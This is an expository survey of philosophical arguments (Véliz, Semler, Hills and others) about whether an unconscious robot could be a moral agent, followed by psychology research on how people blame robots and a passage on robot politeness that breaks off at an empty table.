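Their second argument would apply even if a machine made excellent decisions. Suppose a human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon picks the wrong target only 5% of the time, but moral reasons play no part in its choices. *Should we stop killer robots* uses these invented figures to raise the question of why anyone would prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues answer that soldiers should act for the right reasons, which the weapon can't do. They compare it to a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the people he kills, and to a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even if he shot only at legitimate targets.

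The weapon is more like the sociopath than the racist, because the racist has a bad reason for killing while the weapon supposedly has none. Purves and his colleagues regard their objection as a strong reason against using such weapons, but one that much better results could outweigh. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, argues that even if they are right that reasons matter in war, they still need to explain why a machine couldn't have them. Two of them, writing with Brian Talbot in 2017, said robots couldn't because they lack consciousness, but Semler objects that they did not explain why consciousness was necessary.

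In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise afterwards, all without feeling any pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that we can imagine such a creature but that calling it a moral agent makes no sense. She describes today's algorithms as something like functional moral zombies, because they already make some decisions that affect people as a moral agent's decisions would.

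Véliz reasons that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like. In her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything either, so its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Because it values nothing, it cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, Véliz says, the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea how they feel. The care patient's dizziness would be an instruction in the same way. Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are a single category, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience.

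Language models have weakened part of Véliz's case, her claim that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it one way or another. A language model that planned the care robot's actions might well change its plan if the patient explained that she wanted a clear head for her granddaughter's wedding. Véliz could still deny that the model treats the wedding as a reason, but she can no longer support this by arguing that explanations don't change what machines do.

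As Semler reports, Raffaele Rodogno holds that we can use the concept *morally wrong* correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares this concept to the concept *red*. A blind woman with a device that identified the light frequency of everything she touched could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she could not grasp how colours relate to moods such as calmness, because that depends on how they look. Rodogno thinks that someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what it means for something to be wrong. *The heart of an AI* takes a related view, that AI cannot yet make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks the capacity for emotions such as sympathy.

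### Semler's reply

Semler (2025) imagines engineers who ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, but who cannot make it conscious. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities most likely to require consciousness. Her argument opposes the view of Véliz, who supervised her doctoral thesis at Oxford with Alison Hills. Semler also uses Hills's work on moral understanding.

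The first capacity is intentional action, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that none of these has to involve experience. A woman may rely on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but holding that belief does not feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. The most popular theories identify beliefs with internal representations, patterns of behaviour or states with the right causes and effects, none of which requires experience. If one of these theories is correct, the care robot could believe that the patient had refused her tablet and intend to tell the nurse.

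However, the traveller and the teacher are both conscious. Someone could argue that the traveller's belief is a belief only because she could bring it consciously to mind, which a robot could never do. Semler's examples don't rule this out, so her case depends more on the theories of belief. Philosophers who think that consciousness is essential to the mind may reject those theories too.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. This includes being able to recombine it with other concepts, so someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts probably also requires distinguishing moral rules from conventions, so the care robot should recognise that lying to the patient is wrong in a way that serving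 her soup after her pudding is not.

Pain is the hardest concept for Semler, because understanding it seems to partly involve knowing how pain feels. She replies that when we think about other people's pain, we use a third-person version of the concept. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

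Semler also thinks that Rodogno's blind woman does have the concept *red*, even if she can't draw every conclusion that a sighted person can. The woman could learn that blue makes people feel calm, and could guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. Semler compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees red, but according to Semler they assume that she already had the concept.

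Both women are good evidence that someone can have a concept without the matching experience, but not that someone could have it without any experiences at all. The blind woman may know how a warm bath calms her, which can help her understand what it means to call blue calming. Mary has seen black and white. A robot that wasn't conscious would have no experiences to draw on.

Semler divides the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. The agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against possible actions, and be able to change its decision because of them. The care robot has to notice that the patient is dizzy, count this against pressing her to take the tablet, and act differently if she isn't dizzy. None of this obviously involves feelings. The robot could learn about the dizziness from what she says or from how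 she walks.

Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler answers that people often decide without such a feeling, or decide against it. A tired nurse may feel strongly inclined to ignore the call button but answer it because she has thought about why it matters. If we learned that feelings had never influenced a colleague's sensible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

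Whether the information changes the robot's decision is fairly easy to test. An engineer could have the patient refuse the tablet because of its taste instead of dizziness, and see whether the robot acts differently. It is harder to say what treating something *as* a reason requires. Semler says the information must feature as a reason when the agent evaluates its options, but this is nearly circular and doesn't explain how a reason differs from one of Véliz's weighted items on a list. Semler's account of the fourth capacity, moral understanding, comes closer to explaining the difference.

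### Understanding why an act is wrong

Someone could follow a moral rulebook and give each consideration the weight it prescribes without understanding why the rules are as they are. Semler describes what this person lacks using a list of six abilities from Hills, who thinks that understanding why something is so requires all six.

Suppose the patient's son suggests crushing the heart tablet into her porridge. This would be wrong because she knows what the tablet is for and has refused it, and the decision is hers. On Hills's account, the care robot would understand why this would be wrong if it had the following abilities.

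| Ability | What the care robot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Follow the nurse when she explains that hiding the tablet would take the decision away from the patient |
| Explain it in its own words | Tell the son why it won't hide the tablet, without just repeating the nurse |
| Infer the conclusion from the reason | Hear that the patient understands what the tablet is for and has refused it, and conclude that hiding it would be wrong |
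| Infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hear that she has refused a bath, and conclude that it would be wrong to trick her into having one |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Hear that hiding the tablet would be wrong, and pick out her refusal as the reason, not the taste of the porridge |
| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | Hear that the trick with the bath would be wrong, and pick out her refusal again, not the slippery floor |

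Semler argues that these are abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations, and that none of them requires consciousness. The fourth and sixth are especially useful, because a robot that had only memorised an answer about tablets would have no answer about baths. A current language model would probably manage all six in this case, since people have written a great deal about consent to medical treatment. That would show moral performance but not necessarily moral competence. Semler does not claim otherwise, and she doubts that using moral concepts is enough to have them.

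Paulina Sliwa thinks that accounts like Hills's confuse understanding something with being able to put it into words. An experienced nurse may see at once that a relative is bullying a patient without being able to explain how she knows. For Sliwa, understanding is knowing right from wrong, and our feelings give us a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong. A robot without feelings might therefore understand less richly, but Semler notes that Sliwa also allows for other ways of understanding, and argues that the robot could still understand enough.

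### Psychopathy and autism

Philosophers have looked to people with unusual empathy for evidence about the role of feeling in moral agency. According to Semler, Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack it but can still deliberate about morality and make moral judgements.

In 2014, Elisa Aaltola distinguished cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. She relied on the view that autistic people have low cognitive but high affective empathy, and that psychopaths have the reverse. She concluded that moral agents need affective rather than cognitive empathy. If she is right, moral agency requires consciousness, because sharing a feeling requires feeling something.

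Semler questions two assumptions that Aaltola's argument depends on. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality perfectly well but don't care about it. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be their many problems with governing their own behaviour rationally, rather than their lack of affective empathy. The description of autistic people is also uncertain, because it comes from a hypothesis about an imbalance between the two kinds of empathy, and autistic people differ a great deal from one another.

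Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency. Many psychopaths are clever and can report what other people consider wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. She follows Neil Levy, who argued that they are not full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Psychopaths are sentient, which is an obvious difficulty, but Véliz answers that she considers sentience necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. She adds that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, citing research in which people with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous.

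That correlation fits her view, but it doesn't show that feeling less pain makes people callous, let alone that feeling none would make moral agency impossible. Everyone in these studies is conscious, so the studies can't show what an agent without experiences could do. They give some support to the more modest claim that human beings who feel less for others tend to behave worse towards them. Semler accepts that feelings help people to act well, and even that *human* moral agency may require emotion.

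### Whether a little experience is necessary

In the strongest version of her view, Véliz requires only that moral agents have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. They need not have had every kind of pain. A man who will never give birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her. The blind woman and Mary also meet this requirement, because they have had plenty of other experiences.

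Semler doubts that a little experience can give someone this much understanding. People who have felt ordinary sadness don't thereby know what it is like to be severely depressed, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that they do. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is one. We can also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. She argues that in all these cases, people's understanding doesn't come from their own experience.

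These examples show that our own experience is often a poor guide to other people's, but they don't show that someone with no experience at all could understand that suffering matters. Semler admits that this part of her argument is speculative because no such being exists. She says her opponents would still have to explain why merely knowing that pain is bad isn't enough for understanding wrongness, and how having felt some pain helps an agent to understand morality more broadly.

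The badness of pain seems to lie largely in how it feels, so a robot that has never felt pain may know that it is bad without fully grasping why. The case for requiring consciousness is harder to make for wrongs that have little to do with pain. It would be wrong, for example, to hide a patient's tablet in her porridge even if she never tasted it or found out. To understand this, the robot has to grasp that she gets to decide whether to take the tablet, and it is hard to see how having felt pain would help. A robot without consciousness might therefore understand deception and broken promises much better than cruelty.

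The zombie is the clearest test because it has every ability that a person has but no experiences. Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no good reason not to hold it responsible. Véliz considers a zombie that is standing on someone's foot and steps off when the person says that it hurts. Because the zombie has never felt pain, she doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given. She also doubts that its goals are really its own, because it can't feel that it approves of them.

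They describe much the same creature and reach opposite conclusions, so the thought experiment can't settle the matter by itself. They disagree about whether understanding consists only of abilities like those on Hills's list. If it does, the zombie has understanding by definition. If understanding also includes something that a complete set of abilities would leave out, the zombie may lack it. Zombies may also be impossible, because anything that functions exactly like a person may have to be conscious. In that case, moral agency might still require consciousness, but this wouldn't rule out a robot that functioned exactly as we do, since it would be conscious too.

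### Motivation and blame

A defender of the consciousness requirement could grant that the care robot understands why it should call the nurse but argue that it has no motive to do so. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs don't move us to act morally unless we also have passions. She is not persuaded by talk of AI systems having "drives", because a system may find more efficient ways to do what its designers built it for without considering the task worthwhile.

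Semler replies that the claim that only feelings can motivate us comes close to psychological egoism, which in one version holds that people always act to maximise their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject egoism, and followers of Kant think that we can do our duty whatever we feel. But Véliz doesn't have to be an egoist. A nurse may sit with a dying patient out of pity, which is a feeling, but with the aim of comforting the patient rather than making herself feel better.

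Semler's better reply is that the robot could have desires of its own. Many philosophers now define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. They also call this view Humean, but it doesn't require a desire to feel like anything. In this sense, a robot could desire that its patients be well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Véliz and Semler can therefore both agree with Hume that belief alone is not enough to produce action, but they disagree about whether desire must be felt.

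The remaining argument concerns blame. Like Sparrow, Véliz thinks nobody can punish a machine that feels nothing, so locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment. She also worries that blaming robots would let the people who built them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that a robot could never deserve blame, since a robot and its makers could share it.

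Semler concedes that some of our practices would be pointless with an agent that felt nothing. Praising the care robot to make it happy, for example, would make no sense. But she argues that the robot could still be praiseworthy, because it did the right thing for the right reason. We make a similar distinction when we blame someone who has died, since they may deserve the blame even though it can't hurt them.

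The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* approaches blame from an engineering perspective and argues that useful military robots must be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. A care robot that waited less after an angry complaint would meet this standard, whether or not it felt hurt. That isn't enough for some philosophers. Emotions are central to P. F. Strawson's and David Shoemaker's theories of responsibility, and on such theories a being that can't feel guilt or resent an injury may be unable to take part in the relationships that make blame appropriate. Semler accepts that people who hold these theories will not be convinced by her. She has no argument that the theories are false, so her conclusion is only as strong as the case for basing responsibility on an agent's response to reasons.

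### What follows for robots today

Semler says readers can take her conclusion in two ways. On the bolder reading, a robot with all the relevant capacities except consciousness would be a moral agent. On the more cautious reading, people who say moral agents must be conscious now have to explain why. The cautious reading is better supported, since she has no example of an agent without consciousness and has to leave room for rival theories of responsibility.

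Neither conclusion implies that any existing machine is a moral agent. Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots are not, and that there is "still a long road ahead". The four capacities may even be harder to build into a machine that lacks consciousness, because feelings play such a large part in helping people notice what matters and act quickly. Fourie (2026) calls the idea of an individual non-human moral agent controversial and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the criteria. The care robot might be able to talk about all six of Hills's abilities and still lack stable beliefs or any desire for the patient to be well.

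If Semler is right, though, people can judge whether a robot is a moral agent by looking for the capacities, without first finding out whether it is conscious, which nobody knows how to do. They would still have to decide which jobs to give it. Semler allows that some moral decisions should perhaps be left to conscious beings, but thinks each kind of decision needs a separate argument. A patient who wanted to stop taking her heart tablets for good might reasonably want to discuss it with someone who knew what it was like to be ill.

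## How people blame robots and judge their moral capacities

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot that feels nothing could deserve blame, but psychologists can study how people blame robots without settling that dispute. If a care robot waited too long to act and the patient fell ill, her son might blame the robot, the nurse or the hospital. Researchers want to know how he would divide the blame, whether he would judge a human carer differently for the same delay, and what he would have to believe about the robot to blame it at all.

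### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, or short written stories. A researcher might write one story in which a care robot waits an hour before calling the nurse, and a second that is identical except that the carer is human. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, so any large difference in average blame should come from the change of agent. Vignettes are cheap, and for some decisions there is no good alternative. Malle and Scheutz point out in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that nobody can run a live experiment on life-and-death choices. But participants have to imagine the robot, and they may imagine different ones.

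Videos and virtual reality show every participant the same robot. Virtual reality also lets participants stand beside a robot while it does something dangerous, without anyone getting hurt. Live robots are more realistic still, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature caused a difference in people's reactions. They also misunderstand speech and break down. Many laboratories therefore run Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Participants may then be reacting to a robot more capable than any that exists.

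Researchers also choose between asking people what they think and watching what they do. Moving a slider to show how much blame a robot deserves is a self-report, while arguing with the robot is a behaviour. The two measures can give different results, because blaming a robot on a slider has no consequences for the person doing it, and people shout at printers without believing that the printer did anything wrong.

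Results from vignettes can depend heavily on wording. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* describes experiments on how people judge good and bad consequences of the same agent's actions. At first, participants thought a human was more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, and that the human had intended the bad ones more. After the researchers removed descriptions of the agent's mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and participants held both humans and robots more responsible for good consequences than for bad ones.

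The samples are another weakness. Many participants are students or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, often for less than a dollar. In one of Malle and Scheutz's experiments, about a quarter of participants got one of two simple questions about the story wrong. In 2021 Daniel Ullman, Salomi Aladia and Bertram Malle used research on trust in robots as a case study of how hard it is to replicate findings in this field. Experiments on moral dilemmas are also hard to replicate, but researchers have repeated them often enough to see which results replicate.

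### Sacrificing one person to save four

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is working in a coal mine and notices a train with no brakes, carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner who is working there and can't hear it coming. Participants judged what the agent should do, and how much blame it deserved for what it did.

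Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. They generally thought the repairman was permitted to switch the train, yet they blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing.

The mine experiments are weaker evidence than they first seemed that people want robots to be utilitarians, who do whatever has the best overall results. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the first of the 2015 experiments and found that 73.5% of participants thought the robot was permitted to switch the train, against 65.4% for the repairman. With only 127 participants, chance could easily have produced that gap. The paper adds that in later, unpublished replications, Americans held robots and humans to the same norm. However, researchers concluded from a set of over 80 randomised experiments,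 cited in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, in which a robot had to rescue somebody. Participants judged the robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident. People may therefore dislike a robot that does nothing, but still not want it to decide only by how many lives it can save.

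The finding about blame has held up better in later experiments. Malle and Scheutz repeated the experiment with drawings of the repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary AI system. Komatsu and colleagues tested 503 people in Japan, then ran a second experiment in both countries and analysed the judgements of 1,134 people. In some versions, the agent stops the train by opening a chute instead of switching the rails. The table gives average blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". For experiments with drawings, the robot figures are for the mechanical-looking robot.

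| Experiment | Robot sacrifices one | Robot does nothing | Human sacrifices one | Human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, switch, drawings | 24.0 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| US, chute, text only | 26.4 | 26.4 | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| US, chute, drawings | 33.6 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Japan, switch, text only | 36.3 | 30.4 | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| Japan and US, chute, text only | 42.4 | 23.7 | 41.2 | 14.3 |

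In every row, people blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a repairman would hesitate to kill someone, and so excuse him, but find this harder with a robot. In the first three rows, the biggest difference is that people blame the human much more for making the sacrifice. This difference disappears in the last two rows, where people also blame the robot more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. So saying that people blame robots for inaction is misleading unless the comparison is with humans.

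The effect is also fairly small. Psychologists often measure a difference between two groups with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between their averages by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). For doing nothing in the last row, this gives

d = (23.7 − 14.3) / 26.4 ≈ 0.36

Even an experiment with 60 people in each group would detect a difference of this size only about half the time. Malle and Scheutz published a second experiment that failed to replicate their first. It spread 941 people over 32 versions of the story, or about 30 per version. The Americans in Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment also showed no significant difference when analysed separately from the Japanese participants.

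Malle and Scheutz concluded that people treat only mechanical-looking robots differently from humans. In their first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing, although the stories were identical. Their conclusion is plausible but not well established, because the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant. The difference between the human and the mechanical robot also disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner".

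Scheutz and Malle also tested a story in which the agent uses the one person as a means of saving the four, rather than killing him as a side effect. According to Komatsu and colleagues, the contrast between acting and doing nothing depended on whether the agent was a robot, with an average effect size of d = 0.25 across Scheutz and Malle's studies with over 3,000 Americans.

In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants rejected the artificial agents as targets of blame. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, 25.1% of American and 18.7% of Japanese participants rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement. People who reject a robot in this way typically say that it has no moral compass or that its programmers are responsible, and many set the blame slider to zero. An average blame rating of 30 may therefore combine people who blame the robot quite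 strongly with people who think the question makes no sense.

Far fewer people objected to saying what the robot was permitted to do than to blaming it. Komatsu and colleagues explain that a norm can apply to a robot if it is able to follow rules, but blaming it for a decision assumes that it could weigh conflicting reasons and choose between them. Many participants seem to share the philosophers' view that a moral agent must do more than behave acceptably.

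### The robot that withheld a prize

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, tested whether people would blame a robot that was standing in front of them, which a vignette can't show. Each of 40 undergraduates spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. When the time was up, Robovie wrongly claimed that the student had found only five objects, which cost them the prize. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, quotes one of the researchers as saying that most participants argued with the robot. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

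In 50-minute interviews, 65% of participants held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. Kahn and colleagues relate this to their hypothesis that people may come to see social robots as a new category of thing, neither living being nor mere artefact.

The experiment is valuable because the participants had lost something, and many of them objected directly to the robot before anyone asked them about blame. But only 40 people took part, and 26 of them (65 per cent) held Robovie accountable "to some degree", so the true proportion among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly four-fifths. Roughly two-thirds of participants in the dilemma studies were also willing to blame a robot, but this doesn't count as a replication because holding a robot partly accountable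 for a miscount is very different from blaming one for a death.

### Whether people want machines to decide

The son might think that the care robot should never have been allowed to make the decision, however well it made it. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this attitude. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for a person or a machine to make a decision, whether that agent should be the one to make it, and whether the agent should be forbidden from making it.

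| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that kills four children and misses its target | 2.97 | 1.69 |

These differences are much larger than those in the mine study (d = 1.60 for driving). People also preferred human decision-makers when the outcome was good, so they were not just assuming that machines would make more mistakes. The surgery and drone stories described the person as having a "great capacity" for compassion and the machine as having none, which seems likely to favour the person. When Bigman and Gray removed this description from the drone story, the ratings hardly changed (2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for the machine).

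Bigman and Gray think people object to letting machines make moral decisions partly because machines seem to lack minds. They measured two dimensions of mind, agency (by which they mean the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions) and experience (the ability to feel). On a five-point scale, participants rated the parole computer at 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the human parole board at 3.88 and 3.70. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference can be explained by another, linked these ratings to the reluctance to let the computer decide.

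The public seems to share some of Véliz's doubts about agents that feel nothing. However, a mediation analysis can't prove that perceived mindlessness causes the aversion, because people who dislike a machine might also rate its mind lower. Bigman and Gray's eighth study tested this better by changing how much the machine seemed to feel, but the aversion didn't decrease. It did decrease when the machine only advised a human, and also when its superior expertise was made especially obvious. A hospital would therefore probably do better to let the care robot recommend a call than to give it a sympathetic voice.

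These results don't contradict those from the mine study, because someone can think that a robot shouldn't control the switch but that, if it does, it shouldn't let four people die.

### Measuring perceived moral agency

Neither blame nor permission directly measures whether people take a robot to be a moral agent. For this, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published a questionnaire in 2019. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), it measures how far people attribute agency or morality to a machine, whether or not the machine has either. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

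The questionnaire measures two dimensions, morality and dependency. The morality items cover both moral reasoning and moral intuition. The dependency items cover whether the machine relies on its programming or on human control, so agreeing with them counts against its autonomy and intentions. If the son thought that the care robot could tell right from wrong but only did what its programmers had decided, he would rate it high on both dimensions, and a single score would hide that combination. The dependency items resemble Deborah Johnson's objection that a computer's intentions belong to the people who made it. These items may be harder to answer about a robot with a trained policy, since nobody wrote the rule it follows.

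J. Gregory Trafton and colleagues published a rival scale of agency in general in 2024. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) explains that people perceive agency when something's actions seem to come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings and less from its surroundings. Its items include whether the entity "has goals" and "can create new goals". An immoral person would also score high on these items, so the scale cannot replace one that measures perceived morality.

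Few researchers have directly measured whether people see machines as moral agents. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies and had to rely on indirect signs, including blame. They found that perceived moral agency can depend on the machine's appearance and human-like behaviour, how researchers present the machine, the participant's age and culture, and whether the setting is military or otherwise high-stakes. They conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines.

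Blame is a poor substitute for a direct measure of perceived moral agency, though, because it also depends on what the agent did. In Malle and Scheutz's text-only story, average blame for the human was 53.0 when he sacrificed one miner and 22.3 when he did nothing, but this doesn't mean he was less of a moral agent when he did nothing. Low blame for a robot could mean either that people think it isn't a moral agent or that they think it did the right thing. Tok and colleagues say only that blame *may* suggest perceived moral agency, and even this inference requires a comparison with a human who did the same thing.

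A finding of "partial" moral agency is also ambiguous. Most people may see robots as somewhat like moral agents, as Robovie's place between the human and the vending machine suggests. Or the finding may be an average of people who fully accept a robot as a moral agent and people who reject the idea, which would fit the large minority in the dilemma studies who refused to blame a robot. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by reporting how individual answers are distributed.

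### Machines that can talk back

Kahn and colleagues expected more people to hold robots accountable as robots got better at language and social interaction. Language models have now given robots much of that ability, so a care robot could explain the one-hour wait to the patient's son, apologise for it, or dispute his account of what happened. Robovie needed a person for that kind of conversation. Recent experiments on AI assistants and other autonomous machines are relevant to the prediction, but they do not test it with a talking robot at the bedside.

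Some of this evidence suggests speech matters less than Kahn and colleagues expected. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study from LMU Munich in which people held AI assistants partly responsible for successes and failures, even though they insisted the assistants were only tools. They gave the assistants credit more often than blame. Whether the assistant communicated in words or by touch made no significant difference. What people say they believe about machines may therefore be a poor predictor of how they assign responsibility.

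Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and that this effect did not differ between machines and humans. When a human and a machine were both involved, more blame for one meant less for the other. The similar effect for machines and humans is at odds with the special treatment of robots in the mine story. One possible reason is that people can disagree about what the norm requires in a dilemma like the mine story, but agree more easily on blame when somebody has clearly broken a rule.

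The psychologist Minjoo Joo designed three studies to test whether people who see a human-like mind in an AI system blame the system more and the people involved less. If so, a company might avoid some blame by giving its care robot a thoughtful manner, even if the manner had no effect on the robot's decisions.

These results may not apply to robots in general. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) points out that much of the research has tested only one or a few machines, or "AI" in the abstract, although machines differ in appearance, purpose and how much emotion they express. A son may judge a robot that brings his mother tea and gives her advice quite differently from a chatbot that gives her the same advice.

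### Whether being blamed could make a robot a moral agent

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* quotes Moor's description of a moral agent as someone "to whom merit or blame can be attributed". Here "can" could mean either that people are able to blame the agent or that their blame could be correct. Under the first meaning, Robovie is a moral agent, but so is a printer, because people are able to blame printers too. To apply the second, we need to know something about the robot as well as about the people who blame it.

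Human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, Time magazine reported, and the participants who blamed it for the miscount were blaming it for something researchers had planned. Their answers are good evidence of how students react to a robot that seems autonomous, but they cannot show that it was morally accountable. The philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer note that philosophers consider it "patently absurd" to blame robots, yet people do so in some contexts. To help explain this, they ran an experiment with 513 people on whether the public ascribes guilty states of mind, such as knowingly running a risk, to AI systems. Explaining why people blame machines would not establish that they are right to do so.

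*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, reports that ordinary people's views are close to one functionalist conception of machine agency. This conception holds that we should treat certain AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people they affect, and that sanctions or rewards should go to the humans who caused the system to act as it did. If the paper is right about people's views, the public might easily accept this policy. But its advocates still have to show that it works, and popularity alone would not make the machines moral agents in the stringent sense.

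The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the sharp contrast between what a robot is and how people treat it. In papers from around 2010, he argued that we judge whether other people are moral agents by how they appear to us, without ever checking that they have the inner states moral agency is supposed to require. He thought we could do the same with robots. In related work, mostly about moral patients, he argued that an entity's moral standing comes from its relations with others and the way a community talks and lives, not from the entity by itself.

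Some statuses depend on recognition. A banknote is money because people accept it, and a nurse is a ward manager because the hospital treats her as one. If moral agency were like this, people's willingness to blame robots would be part of what made them moral agents, so the experiments would be evidence about the robots themselves. But a robot could then gain or lose moral agency when an illustrator redrew it or a researcher rephrased a question, and the participants who blamed Robovie couldn't have been mistaken.

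A defender of Coeckelbergh's view can reply that recognition means a settled practice among people who know the relevant facts, not the first reaction of a student whom researchers have deceived. This answers the objection from the Robovie study, but it raises the question of which facts are relevant. People deciding whether to recognise the care robot would presumably ask whether it understood the patient's refusal and could have acted on it for the right reasons, and defenders of the functional and standard accounts already disagree about those capacities.

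A more serious objection comes from history. Some societies have refused to treat enslaved people as full moral agents. If recognition made someone a moral agent, those societies would have been right, but they were terribly wrong. Recognition seems to explain who is included in our practices of praise and blame better than it explains who deserves to be.

Blaming a robot can still affect who has to answer for a harm. Meier and colleagues found that people who blame a machine more tend to blame the humans involved less, so a son who is furious with the care robot may never ask who approved the one-hour wait.

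## How a robot's politeness affects trust and compliance

The way a care robot asks a patient to take a tablet may influence whether she takes it. The robot could give an order, such as "Take your tablet", or ask a question, such as "Would you like your tablet now?" Wording is easy to change, so researchers have run many experiments on whether people trust polite robots more and are more likely to do what these robots ask.

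### Two theories of politeness

Experimenters mostly borrow their idea of politeness from the study of human conversation. The most popular source is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, according to *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024). The theory's central concept is face, the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the desire for approval, and negative face is the desire to act without interference. A robot that asks a patient to take her tablet threatens her negative face by putting pressure on her. It may also threaten her positive face by suggesting that she is forgetful.

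Brown and Levinson describe five ways to deal with such a threat, from the most direct to the most cautious:

- Ask baldly: "Take your tablet."
- Use positive politeness, which expresses approval or solidarity: "You're doing so well. Let's have that tablet."
- Use negative politeness, which stresses the other person's freedom: "Sorry to disturb you. Could you take your tablet, if you're ready?"
- Drop a hint: "It's eight o'clock."
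- Don't ask at all.

The greater the threat, the further down the list a speaker should go. Brown and Levinson estimate the threat, which they call the weight of the request, by adding three quantities:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the request is in their culture. The table shows the formula applied to invented values from 1 to 5.

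| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
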